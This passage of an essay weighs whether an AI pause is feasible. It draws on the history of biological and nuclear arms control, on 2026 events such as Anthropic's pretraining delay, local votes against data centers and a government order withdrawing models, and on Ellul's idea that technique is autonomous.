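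Biological weapons are harder for believers in inevitability to explain. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and an international ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme, so at least one great power thought the weapons worth having. Yet the United States did not suffer for stopping, as believers in inevitability would expect a country to do when its rival continues. This was mainly because it had nuclear weapons, and germs were a poor substitute for them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet programme could continue because the treaty had no inspectors, and a pause on AI would be exposed to the same kind of cheating.

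Barnett and colleagues say the true test is nuclear weapons, which nothing else can replace. Nine states have them, while Germany, Japan and many others could have built the weapons but chose not to, partly because allies protected them and inspectors monitored their reactors. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, but no great power has given up its weapons. Restraint has limited the spread of an efficient and badly wanted technology without reversing it, which suggests that an agreement on AI would be easier to reach before several states depend on the systems it forbids.

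### Three events of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

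The delay counts against automatism as a description of individual choices, since a leading firm voluntarily chose the slower course. The forecast fits Dafoe's account, in which one competitor's restraint barely changes the trend. The forecast doesn't show what a joint pause would achieve, because competitors would then stop too.

On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. This is the organised opposition that Jedlička finds missing from the forecasts. Still, most of these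 complaints concern where a building stands and what it consumes, and a company can answer them by building elsewhere. The votes would threaten AI development only if refusals became common enough to leave too few suitable sites.

The American government went further than either. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes both the order and a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The episode refutes the crudest version of the claim that AI cannot be stopped, since a government took a leading laboratory's best models off the market. But the order governed access to finished models and did not stop anyone from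 training new ones.

According to Gertz, Ellul thought the state faced a dilemma because restraining technology endangers security and overseeing it depends on technicians. Ellul died in 1994, so applying this to the June order is an inference. On this reading, the government could not keep the models off the market for long without giving up an advantage to rivals, so it restored them after 19 days. Using its power over AI also made the state more technical, because it needed a standing arrangement for examining new models, which makes officials more dependent on technical experts, including those at the companies they oversee.

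The same dates also fit a simpler explanation, in which officials had a specific worry, settled it and lifted the order. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing why officials restored the models. If they were still worried but feared losing ground to China, that would support Ellul. A restriction that a government kept in force for years, despite known harm to its own economic or military strength, would be strong evidence against him.

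### Whether an enforced pause would itself be technique

An enforced pause would need a register of advanced chips, inspections of data centers and a way to measure the computing used in a training run. All of these would count as technique in Ellul's sense, which includes administration and policing. He used the police as an example of how techniques become linked, because police methods draw on those of propaganda, administration and economics.

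Ellul would also have reason to expect the inspection apparatus to grow. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller installations, and might eventually have to monitor ordinary businesses and universities. Ellul's concept of self-augmentation describes this growth well. People who fear concentrated state power already object to a pause on similar grounds.

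A pause on AI need not fail just because enforcing it takes technique. International inspectors use seals, cameras and material accounts to check that reactor fuel does not end up in bombs. Their work is itself technique, and it helps keep some governments from building a weapon they would like to have. If a defender of Ellul counted even a successful pause as a victory for technique, the thesis would be true whether or not governments stopped AI, so it could not support the claim that AI cannot be stopped.
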